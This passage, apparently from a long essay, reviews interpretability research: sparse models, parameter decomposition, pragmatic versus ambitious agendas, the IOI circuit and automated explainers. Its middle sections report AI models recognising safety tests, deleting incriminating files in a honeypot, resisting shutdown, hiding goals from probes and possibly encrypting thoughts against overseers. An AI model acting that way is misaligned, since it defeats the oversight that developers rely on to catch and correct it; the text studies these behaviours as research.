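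In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of circuits. They removed a weight, found the places in a text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On text that the language model had not seen, about 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled from OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. The figures were 9.6% for a sparse model trained on stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense model. Sparse training clearly helps, but even in a model built to be understood, most of the non-zero weights still have no short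 explanation.

There has been more progress on reducing the compute required. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing dense model instead of a new one and approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. When the replacements matched the original equally well, this method's circuits needed fewer active connections than those from competing methods. The paper applies the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, but replaces only one matrix at a time. In GPT-2 Small, it replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices, after some further training to stop errors from accumulating.

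### Parameter decomposition and singular learning theory

Parameter decomposition also works on existing models, but it looks for parts that the network uses together. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the approach, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a more practical version. The latest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, half of whom work at the company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix *W* as a sum of very simple matrices:

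$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each of these subcomponents reads one direction in the activations (*V*) and writes one direction (*U*). Training favours decompositions in which few subcomponents matter for any given token and the rest can be absent in any combination, including the most damaging one an adversary can find. Without this requirement, someone could reproduce all of the model's answers by inventing a separate component for every training example, but that would be a lookup table and explain nothing. The requirement also bears on a question a mathematician raised in a comment on Gao's essay, whether every region of the data might have its own valid explanation with no single explanation covering them all.

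The team decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. With all of them switched on, the reconstruction predicted text as well as the original model had after 82% of its training. With only the important ones on, it matched the original after only 8% to 12% of its training. That is a large loss, though the researchers note that inserting a sparse autoencoder into a single layer of GPT-4 had reduced that model to about 10%. An adversarial search can also defeat the decomposition if it runs for long enough. The researchers said when announcing the paper that the approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. One commenter worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind a deceptive character, might be active on too many tokens for a method that relies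 on sparse use. Someone replied, conceding that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are all in use at every position.

Singular learning theory instead starts with how far a network's weights can move without making its predictions worse. Near the trained weights, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ as ε gets smaller, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. For example, λ is 1 when the loss is *u*² + *v*², because both weights matter and the good settings form a disc. It falls to ½ when the loss is (*u* + *v*)², since changes to *u* and *v* can cancel and the good settings form a strip. So λ measures how many directions the data constrain. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that estimates of λ jump at particular moments in training as new internal structure forms. Researchers in developmental interpretability track these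 jumps, so far mostly in small networks. They hope to detect automatically when and where a mechanism appears, and then study what it does by other means.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this hope on a bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B, which they had identified using interventions. They measured how tightly the task constrained each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training. Changes in one such measure tracked changes in the components' causal effects, with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. This measure reflects ordinary curvature, which researchers can calculate without the full theory. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that the theory's practical use is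 limited because real networks are finite and have so many dimensions. On this evidence, the theory is better seen as a possible source of clues about where to look than as a route to full explanations.

### Objections to the goal

In the longest objection under Gao's essay, the commenter argues that full understanding is unattainable if it means that some person could answer any question about a model, because a model absorbs much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of that. Even if the person only had to answer one question at a time and could look up the relevant details, being certain of the answer would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, so they would still have to account for the whole model.

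A defender could make the still weaker claim that answers based on mechanisms are much more reliable than the alternatives. The commenter is less optimistic about this than before because of "self-repair". When researchers disable one component, others often take over part of its work, so the component looks less important than it was. Some attention heads also push against the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows the difficulty even in a small model designed for interpretability. It extracted circuits of 20 neurons for 16 prompts. On average the circuits alone reproduced the original predictions almost exactly, but in five cases removing the circuit left the predicted word with more than a fifth of its original probability. In such cases the circuit is sufficient but not fully necessary, and an explanation that mentions only the circuit leaves out a second route to the same answer.

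The first part of the objection is the easiest to answer, because a team can document a large operating system well enough to find most faults even though no single engineer understands every line. The point about hidden structure is much harder to answer, and it rules out certainty from any partial explanation. It is less of a problem for Gao's two arguments, since better debugging and longer-lasting fixes are worth having without certainty. But the commenter then wonders why anyone would call such work ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter likes most of the ambitious research agendas and wants them to continue, so the disagreement is partly about whether to advertise a goal that is probably impossible.

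### Optimising against a signal

Another commenter makes a stronger case for ambitious work than the debugging analogy does. The commenter argues that many pragmatic approaches amount to finding a signal of bad behaviour, such as a probe's output, and then optimising against it. This rewards models whose bad behaviour doesn't trigger the signal. Amodei is wary of training on interpretability results for the same reason.

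Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and a probe detects 18 of them without false alarms. If the developer discards those 18, 2 of the remaining 82 models, or about 2.4%, have a hidden goal. If the developer instead retrains the 18 until the probe no longer detects the goal, and in a third of cases the training hides the goal without removing it, then 6 of the retrained models and the 2 that the probe missed still have a hidden goal. That is 8 of the 100 models, and the probe detects none of them. The commenter accepts that developers can slow this process, for example by using the signal to choose between training methods instead of as a direct training target. Another reply adds that in the worst case a model might encrypt its thoughts so that an overseer couldn't read them.

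Proponents argue that ambitious work could eventually achieve more, because developers who understand a fault can correct its cause instead of suppressing the signal that revealed it. They also argue that a fuller explanation may be harder to evade. The first claim is plausible, but nobody has shown the second for current methods, which leave much of a model unexplained and so leave room to hide something. Optimising interpretability metrics can also produce misleading results, even when the model is not deceptive. Drori's misleading circuits came from optimising hard for small size and low loss.

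The commenter expects opponents' main objection to be that ambitious methods may not work in time. By "promising", the commenter means that an agenda could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. That standard is reasonable for basic research, but Anthropic's team now wants most of its work to help much sooner, within 6 to 18 months.

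## The case for working on concrete safety tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue the goal that Gao defends. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team explains why it stopped and encourages other researchers to do the same. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it particularly values work that could be useful within two to five, in case AGI arrives that soon. But it would want quick feedback even if AGI were twenty years away. It argues that long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps, and that researchers move faster when they can check each one.

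### Why the team gave up on complete explanations

Several technical obstacles convinced the team that near-complete explanations of large models were still far off. Sparse autoencoders leave a significant approximation error. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, so the error isn't just noise. Self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret, and networks designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming efficient enough for frontier models.

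Reasoning models and agents add another difficulty. A model may write thousands of tokens and call outside tools before it answers, and it usually picks each token partly at random. Google DeepMind points out that most mechanistic methods explain only a single pass through the network, which produces one token. If researchers change a sentence in the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue, the reasoning that follows is often completely different, so it is hard to tell what the original sentence contributed.

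Researchers also had more to study. They had theorised for years about models that behave differently when tested, but before 2025 they had seen little more than a model remarking that a question looked like a test. They had also become better at training model organisms with this behaviour. The field's most useful results had come from partial understanding, so Nanda and colleagues are willing to explain only a network's clearer structure and leave its long tail of messy rules unexplained.

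They call ambitious work "one bet among several", accept that it might succeed with more time and investment, and do not say it should stop. They are arguing about where one more researcher would do the most good, which depends partly on how many people already work on each approach. They find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. They answer "Maybe?" to the objection that they are just giving up. They have given up on complete reverse-engineering, but they feel better about their chances of helping AGI go well.

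Their most contentious proposal is that ambitious work should be judged by its results on tasks, like all other work. They would welcome a complicated method from reverse-engineering or singular learning theory if it verifiably worked on an important problem. But a sparse autoencoder with a lower approximation error would not impress them by itself, because nobody knows how low the error has to be or what a given reduction makes possible. They say they learned little from six months of improving such metrics in 2024, and much more once they tried sparse autoencoders on tasks. Gao, by contrast, treats a more faithful explanation as progress in its own right.

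### From a long-term goal to a task for today

The team's process starts with a theory of impact and narrows it to a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal that would bring the world closer to being ready for AGI. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't work on it directly and instead choose a proxy task on a current model. For instance, developers will want to know how aligned future models are, so one North Star is to stop models from acting differently when they are being tested. The proxy task is to try to suppress this behavior in a model that already shows it.

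In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda distinguishes two ways research can fail. Its findings can be false, which an objective task helps reveal, or true but useless, which is why the task needs to serve a larger goal, or North Star.

A proxy task can be a benchmark or, when the aim is to understand something, a prediction that might turn out wrong. For example, if a single direction controls refusal, ablating it should make a model answer harmful requests. Nanda and colleagues want such predictions to be about behaviour. They would give more weight to a finding that a steering vector increases blackmail than to one that a latent is "causally meaningful" and appears to represent evaluations.

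Researchers first try low-effort methods such as prefilling, where they start the model's answer with words such as "My secret plan is" and let it continue. If the standard methods fail, researchers should work out why before inventing a new one. The team has found that each layer of complexity adds settings to tune and places for bugs, which is a particular problem with large models.

For projects that begin with curiosity instead of a task, the team recommends starting in a setting that resembles future systems in important ways and fixing a time limit in advance. It aims for two weeks, with a pause every few days to ask what the big idea is. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should drop the project or extend it once, with a new limit. The team accepts that two weeks is too short for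 some work, such as developing new architectures.

In one project that the team supervised, the task came at the end, as a test of a hypothesis. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from, and found that their predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to recheck its work. The base model was also decent at backtracking if it was given the "Wait". This suggested that reasoning training had mostly taught the model when to use abilities it already had. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to tell it when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

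### When the proxy goes wrong

Researchers who optimise too hard for a proxy may solve only the proxy. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could do well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically.

Even a proxy they admire has this problem. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, teams searched for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. The teams had access to a dataset that included the documents used to plant the goal. Some of these documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful solutions were essentially sophisticated text searches. If a model developed a hidden goal by itself, there might be no such documents to find.

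A proxy can also stop working as models improve. One commenter on the essay expects prefilling to become less effective, because current models don't check for it and smarter ones may. The commenter suggests testing this now by teaching a model organism about prefilling and seeing whether the method still works.

To address this, the team keeps looking for ways in which success at the task could fail to advance the goal, and changes the task when it finds one. Sometimes it would prefer to wait. For example, it considers detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words extremely important, but it is too unsure what such models will look like to study them productively. These precautions are sensible, but they depend heavily on the researchers' judgement, since nobody can check today's proxy against a model that doesn't exist yet. With Gao's metrics, researchers can at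 least test an explanation against an existing model.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The essay's main example is Anthropic's use of steering to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising safety tests. Without steering, the model behaved perfectly on some of them. Better test scenarios would be the obvious solution, but they are hard to write, and most easy ways of producing them fail because models can detect text written by another language model.

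Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes how the researchers made the steering vector. They took two short prompts, one stating that the assistant was undergoing testing and the other that it was having a conversation with a user. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracted one from the other to get the vector, *v*. While the model worked through a test, they then subtracted a multiple of that vector from its activations, *h*, at every token:

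$$v = h_{\text{testing}} - h_{\text{conversation}}, \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

The constant α sets the strength of the steering. If it is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. The researchers tried 14 vectors in all. Four came from pairs of prompts like this one, and ten were latents from a sparse autoencoder with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The results differed a lot between tests:

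| Test | Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic "honeypots" (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

A honeypot tempts the model to misbehave. In one, a model working for a company discovered that a compliance scan was about to expose its own misconduct. During a maintenance window, it could delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused to delete the files. With the testing vector suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them.

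Nanda and colleagues say that steering revealed misalignment "at a rate of roughly 8%". The figure is accurate, but it is the highest result from 14 vectors, at strengths that Anthropic had tuned to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the output. Most vectors gave rates of 0% or between 1% and 5%. The sample is also small, since 8 misaligned actions in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4% to 15%. So the result is decent evidence that the original rate of zero depended partly on the model recognising the test, but a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it believed the situation was real.

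Both teams also raise a possible confounder, which is that the vector might contain something besides evaluation awareness. If it combined "this is a test" with "behave ethically", subtracting it would weaken the model's ethics, and the model would misbehave even if recognising tests had never affected its conduct. Anthropic steered with ten random latents at the same strength as its chosen ones, and these produced no misaligned actions. That rules out the possibility that any strong disturbance would cause misaligned actions, but not the confounder, because a random latent is unlikely to have anything to do with ethics. The better evidence is that neither the prompt pairs nor the passages that activate the chosen latents refer to good or bad behaviour. Anthropic considers the confounder less likely for this reason but cannot definitively exclude it. It also mentions that steering may have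 made the model reason less well, since the model in the file example deleted the evidence without discussing it first, which is unusual.

The case is good evidence for the advice to start simple. A vector made from two sentences worked about as well as latents from a sparse autoencoder, which has to be trained first. In another experiment, an AI auditor held long conversations with the steered model, and at least two vectors, a latent and one made from a pair of prompts, increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. But Anthropic also used the latents to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Latents for fake and fictional content were among those that had become most active on the misalignment tests, which suggested that training had strengthened the model's internal recognition of tests.

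Later work has not made the method look more reliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) steered four models in the other direction, towards recognising tests. The models mentioned evaluations more often, by amounts that varied between models, but Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths. Anthropic has repeated its experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those tests, suppressing recognition of tests made the model more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 had shown a similar pattern in the audits, where it mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own.

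Nanda and colleagues write that Anthropic's ability to evaluate the model broke and that interpretability researchers were able to fix it. "Fix" is too strong, though elsewhere they call it a partial mitigation. Even so, Anthropic learned from the researchers' work, shortly before releasing the model, that one of its most reassuring results was partly an artefact, and it had no other obvious way to find this out.

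### Why models resisted shutdown

The team's other main case is its shutdown study, which did not require examining the model's internals. Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, had first reported that some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team rebuilt the environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. Along with its third maths problem, the model received a notice that asking for the next one would shut it down. The team counted only an immediate request for the next problem as compliance, so a run in which the model explored the environment before asking still counted as a failure.

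| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Clear statement that the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The third condition came from reading the model's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to finish the maths or at least save its progress. In 89% of those cases, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. The clearer instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

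The last two conditions make the explanation more convincing. If self-preservation had driven Gemini's resistance, it should have resisted most when it was about to be wiped and kept resisting after it finished the maths, but it did neither. Even so, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers do not claim that their instructions would work everywhere.

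Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions had not completely eliminated resistance. Palisade's wording was also less effective in Google DeepMind's environment, which the team took as further evidence that the behaviour depends on how the instructions are phrased. Later, Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with Google DeepMind's wording. Nanda's team could not investigate because the models are closed, but it speculates that models trained on code may treat a shutdown script as a puzzle to solve. The essay's verdict that Gemini was "simply confused" is therefore better supported for Gemini in this environment than for shutdown resistance in general. The original study was more careful and did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation.

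A commenter objected that the study had missed the interesting part, which was that the model did realise staying on would help it finish the task and merely gave more weight to an explicit instruction. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut that a more capable model might discover. Someone replied that the results could be explained by a model resisting shutdown because its current task requires it, without assuming that it tries to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The commenter was not reassured, because a model that works out afresh in each task that it should stay on could be just as dangerous. One of the study's authors also agreed that resistance would probably be stronger if the model had acquired the competing goal through training instead of a prompt.

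The study answered a narrow question well, showing with simple methods that this environment was poor evidence for a survival drive, but the commenter's larger worry remains. The team also no longer thinks that methods using a model's internals are inherently more rigorous. But reading the chain of thought works only while models write down the reasoning that matters.

### From "and" to "or"

Neither of these cases is mechanistic interpretability in the traditional sense. Nanda and colleagues define "mechanistic" as being about a model's internals, meaning its weights and activations, and "interpretability" as being about understanding or explaining its behaviour. The two questions are separate, so there are four combinations:

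| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses internals** | Mechanistic interpretability | "Model internals", such as steering a model or monitoring it with probes |
| **Doesn't use internals** | Black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | Standard machine learning |

The evaluation-awareness work belongs in the top right cell, because Anthropic used the model's internals mainly to control it. The shutdown study belongs in the bottom left. The team used to work only on projects that were both mechanistic and about interpretability, but it now accepts projects that meet either criterion, which includes every cell except standard machine learning.

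The team behind this proposal says outright that it is broader than mechanistic interpretability, and doesn't much care what the team is called. It cares more about what people with its training do unusually well, such as working with activations, testing several explanations of a strange behaviour, and noticing things that nobody thought to look for. This is a reasonable way for a team to choose its projects, but it makes the field's record harder to judge, because a success at reading a chain of thought is little evidence of whether research on internals is worth the money.

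### Lindsey's looser method

The evaluation-awareness project did not follow the process the essay recommends. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, then five people, began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more often in test scenarios, and the researchers could tell the idea was promising.

As Nanda and colleagues describe it, Lindsey's group picks an interesting question and tries features, probes, steering and prefilling until it understands what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful before that, and he is wary of focusing on them too much. In this project, a target could have misled the researchers. If they had tried to maximise blackmail, they would have found vectors that cause blackmail, whether or not these had anything to do with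 tests. They could safely aim to suppress the model's recognition of tests, but that was not enough to guide them, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

A project led by Christina Lu, whom Lindsey supervised, started from an even vaguer question: what is the "Assistant" character that a chatbot plays? The team spent a month or two without a clear goal, well beyond Google DeepMind's two weeks. It then found that the main direction of variation in its data seemed to represent how much the model was behaving like the Assistant. The team only settled on a concrete task after this finding. It would hold that direction at a high value and see whether the model became harder to manipulate without losing its abilities. Nanda and colleagues concede that the project might have made no progress if the team had insisted on a proxy task from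 the start.

The Google DeepMind researchers attribute the success of Lindsey's group to good judgement about which leads to follow and early access to new frontier models, which have plenty left to discover. They expect that most of their readers have neither advantage. They had similar access themselves, and when they searched training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, they found curiosities such as the model writing "My trust in reality is fading". But they say the work was much less productive before they had a guiding goal, or "North Star", in mind. A few projects at two companies are too little evidence to show which method is better. Lindsey's group has since moved closer to Google DeepMind's priorities.

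## One circuit by hand or many behaviours by automation

Whether researchers start from a safety problem or from the network itself, they can trace one circuit by hand and test every part of it, or train software to produce rougher explanations of many behaviours. The best-known circuit traced by hand performs indirect object identification (IOI), working out who receives something in a sentence. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found it in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 144 attention heads, and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called it perhaps the third circuit in a real model that anyone understood well at the time.

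### Tracing the indirect object circuit

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A model can get this right by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and writing the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) explains that the task is convenient because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and because researchers can vary the names, places and sentence patterns in a controlled way.

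Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which here is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (*e*^3.56 ≈ 35).

To find the heads responsible, the team used a selective form of patching called path patching:

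1. Run the model on an IOI sentence and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appears twice.
2. Run the IOI sentence again, but give one target, such as the final prediction, a chosen head's output from the other sentence. The other attention heads still receive the original output.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls. A large fall means that the target depends directly on that head.
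4. Make the heads that matter the new targets and repeat, working back from the prediction towards the input.

The search ended with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | Do much the same by using what the previous token heads recorded |
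| S-inhibition | Carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Push against the name they attend to, which makes the model less confident |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying if researchers disable the name movers |

The researchers were surprised to find backup heads. When they disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, an early example of self-repair.

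To test the circuit as a whole, they disabled every head outside it by fixing its output at the average over sentences with three different names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They then removed some of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the full model, which should hurt both equally if the circuit is complete. Removing randomly chosen heads did hurt both equally. But when they searched for sets of heads that would affect the two differently, they found some that left a gap of up to 3.09, so the explanation was missing something important.

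The MLP layers are one candidate. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the task impossible. The team left the role of the MLPs for future work and also could not explain what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend.

The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a mistake. Because the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, they expected that repeating Mary's name as well would cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. Pragmatic researchers want this kind of prediction about behaviour, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit.

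### What later checks changed

The 87% depends heavily on how the team measured it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices, such as disabling individual connections instead of whole heads, or taking replacement activations from one other sentence instead of an average. Some versions gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit preferred "John".

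A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The circuit recovers 100% of the average difference, but the average of its two percentages, 75% and 200%, is 137.5%. A circuit can also match the model's average perfectly while matching it poorly on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

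The values that researchers substitute for the disabled parts of a model help define the task. An average over similar sentences still contains the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right name. If researchers use zeros instead, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next. Both tests are legitimate, but they favour different circuits.

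In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the settings of software that searches for circuits automatically. Of 15,840 combinations of settings from published work, 7,561 produced a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 Small. Half of all pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Differences in circuit size caused some of this disagreement, but 27% of pairs of equal-sized circuits still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The software's circuits therefore agree more often than random ones, but two auditors using it could easily report contradictory findings.

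Circuits that look different can share a mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using common tokens for some and rare ones for others. The circuits looked different but largely worked on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of them shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale checked whether the IOI circuits were interchangeable in this way and found that their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The findings are compatible, since Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and Mahale mostly varied it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for the same task also activate distinct circuits.

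These results mainly count against the idea that each task has one circuit with a definite boundary. The roles Wang and colleagues assigned to individual heads have held up better. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) swapped weights between pairs of heads, reasoning that heads with the same job should be interchangeable. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well a grouping fits this pattern, the 2022 team's classes of heads scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. The score is modest, but the 2022 team did not design the test.

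### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs fall between the two approaches, since software traces the computation and people interpret the result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the outputs of the model's MLP layers instead of reconstructing its own input. At each layer, it activates a few latents, which contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. The researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder to make a "replacement model". Because the transcoder is imperfect, they add error terms that make the replacement model match the original exactly on the prompt they are studying.

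For that prompt, they also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers at their values from the original run. The effect of one latent on another is then its activation multiplied by the connecting weight, so a latent active at 3 with a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the next latent's input. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for the method, calculates these direct effects between input tokens, latents, error terms and possible outputs. The results form a graph of how the prompt led to the answer. Researchers group related latents, read off the main steps, and test their reading by changing latents to see whether the model's output changes as expected.

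Once the transcoder exists, researchers can study a new prompt by running a calculation instead of starting a new research project. The method has produced findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights the finding that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Anthropic's researchers say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. That covers much more than one sentence pattern, but the figure is a share of prompts, and even a satisfying graph can leave out much of the computation.

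Fixing the attention patterns also hides most of what the IOI circuit explains, which is why a head attends to one name and not the other. Wang and colleagues explained attention but left out the MLPs, so the two methods have nearly opposite gaps. In a toy model whose true computation is known, a transcoder can also misrepresent that computation by replacing a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same answer. The usual sparsity penalties can encourage this.

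People also remain the bottleneck in reading the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to group latents automatically by how they respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time. On two circuits for recalling capital cities, the resulting simplified graphs averaged 0.53 on a measure of how much of the prompt's influence on the answer passes through the explained parts of the graph.

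### Descriptions written by language models

In more fully automated work, one language model usually describes a latent and a second tests the description by using it to predict activations. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Suppose the actual activations on "the old king and queen" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. If the description is "the word king", the second model might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is about 0.75, although the description misses one of the two words that activate the latent.

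*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) showed that this kind of omission is common. Its benchmark contains more than 2,000 functions with known rules, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Language model agents, which could choose their own inputs and revise their ideas, tried to describe each function. The best agent failed to adequately describe 48% of them. Its descriptions tended to capture the general rule and miss the local details. Current models would probably do much better, but exceptions matter for safety, as with a model organism that writes secure code except when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

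Scale makes individual mistakes harder to catch. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) generated descriptions for all 32,768 latents in one dictionary, and they estimate a dictionary's quality from a random sample of 400. A sample that size gives a good estimate of average quality, but it doesn't show whether a particular description is right. The errors may also have a common cause, as Barez and colleagues warn. If the describing model tends to report a passage's topic when the latent responds to the passage's grammar, and this makes 5% of the descriptions wrong, more than 1,600 descriptions will contain the same kind of error. A similar model making the predictions might have the same tendency and fail to expose the error.

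### The case for training the explainer

Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research group, argue that off-the-shelf language models limit automated interpretability because nobody trained them for the job. One of the researchers expanded on the alternative of training models for it in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (December 2025), which responds to both Nanda's essay and Gao's. The author thinks pragmatic researchers are right to ground their work in measurable behaviour but pay too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones. Ambitious researchers take that structure seriously, the author says, but their approach is indirect and may be impossible.

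The proposal is to train an assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning something important about a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the neurons that turn a behaviour on and off. Researchers would train it on many examples and design it so that people can extract what it has learned. Training would reward the assistant for understanding the whole network, which is Gao's goal. People would ask it specific questions, often with answers they can check, as Nanda's team prefers.

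On this view, sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. Researchers could replace the list of features with something more structured, such as logical formulas. They could also reward the assistant for answers that help a person understand the model, with another language model standing in for the person.

The proposal has two advantages. A prediction about a model's behaviour is right or wrong, so researchers get the feedback that Gao's strictest metrics don't yet provide. Progress also depends more on data and computing power than on the number of skilled people. The author appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which use more computation tend to overtake methods built on human insight. One commenter hopes developers could base safety arguments on the assistant's list of concepts, much as they now do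 on a model's chain of thought.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a good enough assistant would understand the whole model. Like a probe, an assistant can predict behaviour from a signal that only correlates with the cause. Even if the assistant did understand everything, people would still see only what it reports.

### Concept decoders and activation verbalisers

A predictive concept decoder has two parts. The encoder reads an activation, *h*, from a middle layer of the model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores 32,768 concepts, keeps the 16 strongest at each token, and turns them back into a vector:

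$$h' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b)$$

The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives *h'* and a question in ordinary words, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to pass on information that would help answer many different questions.

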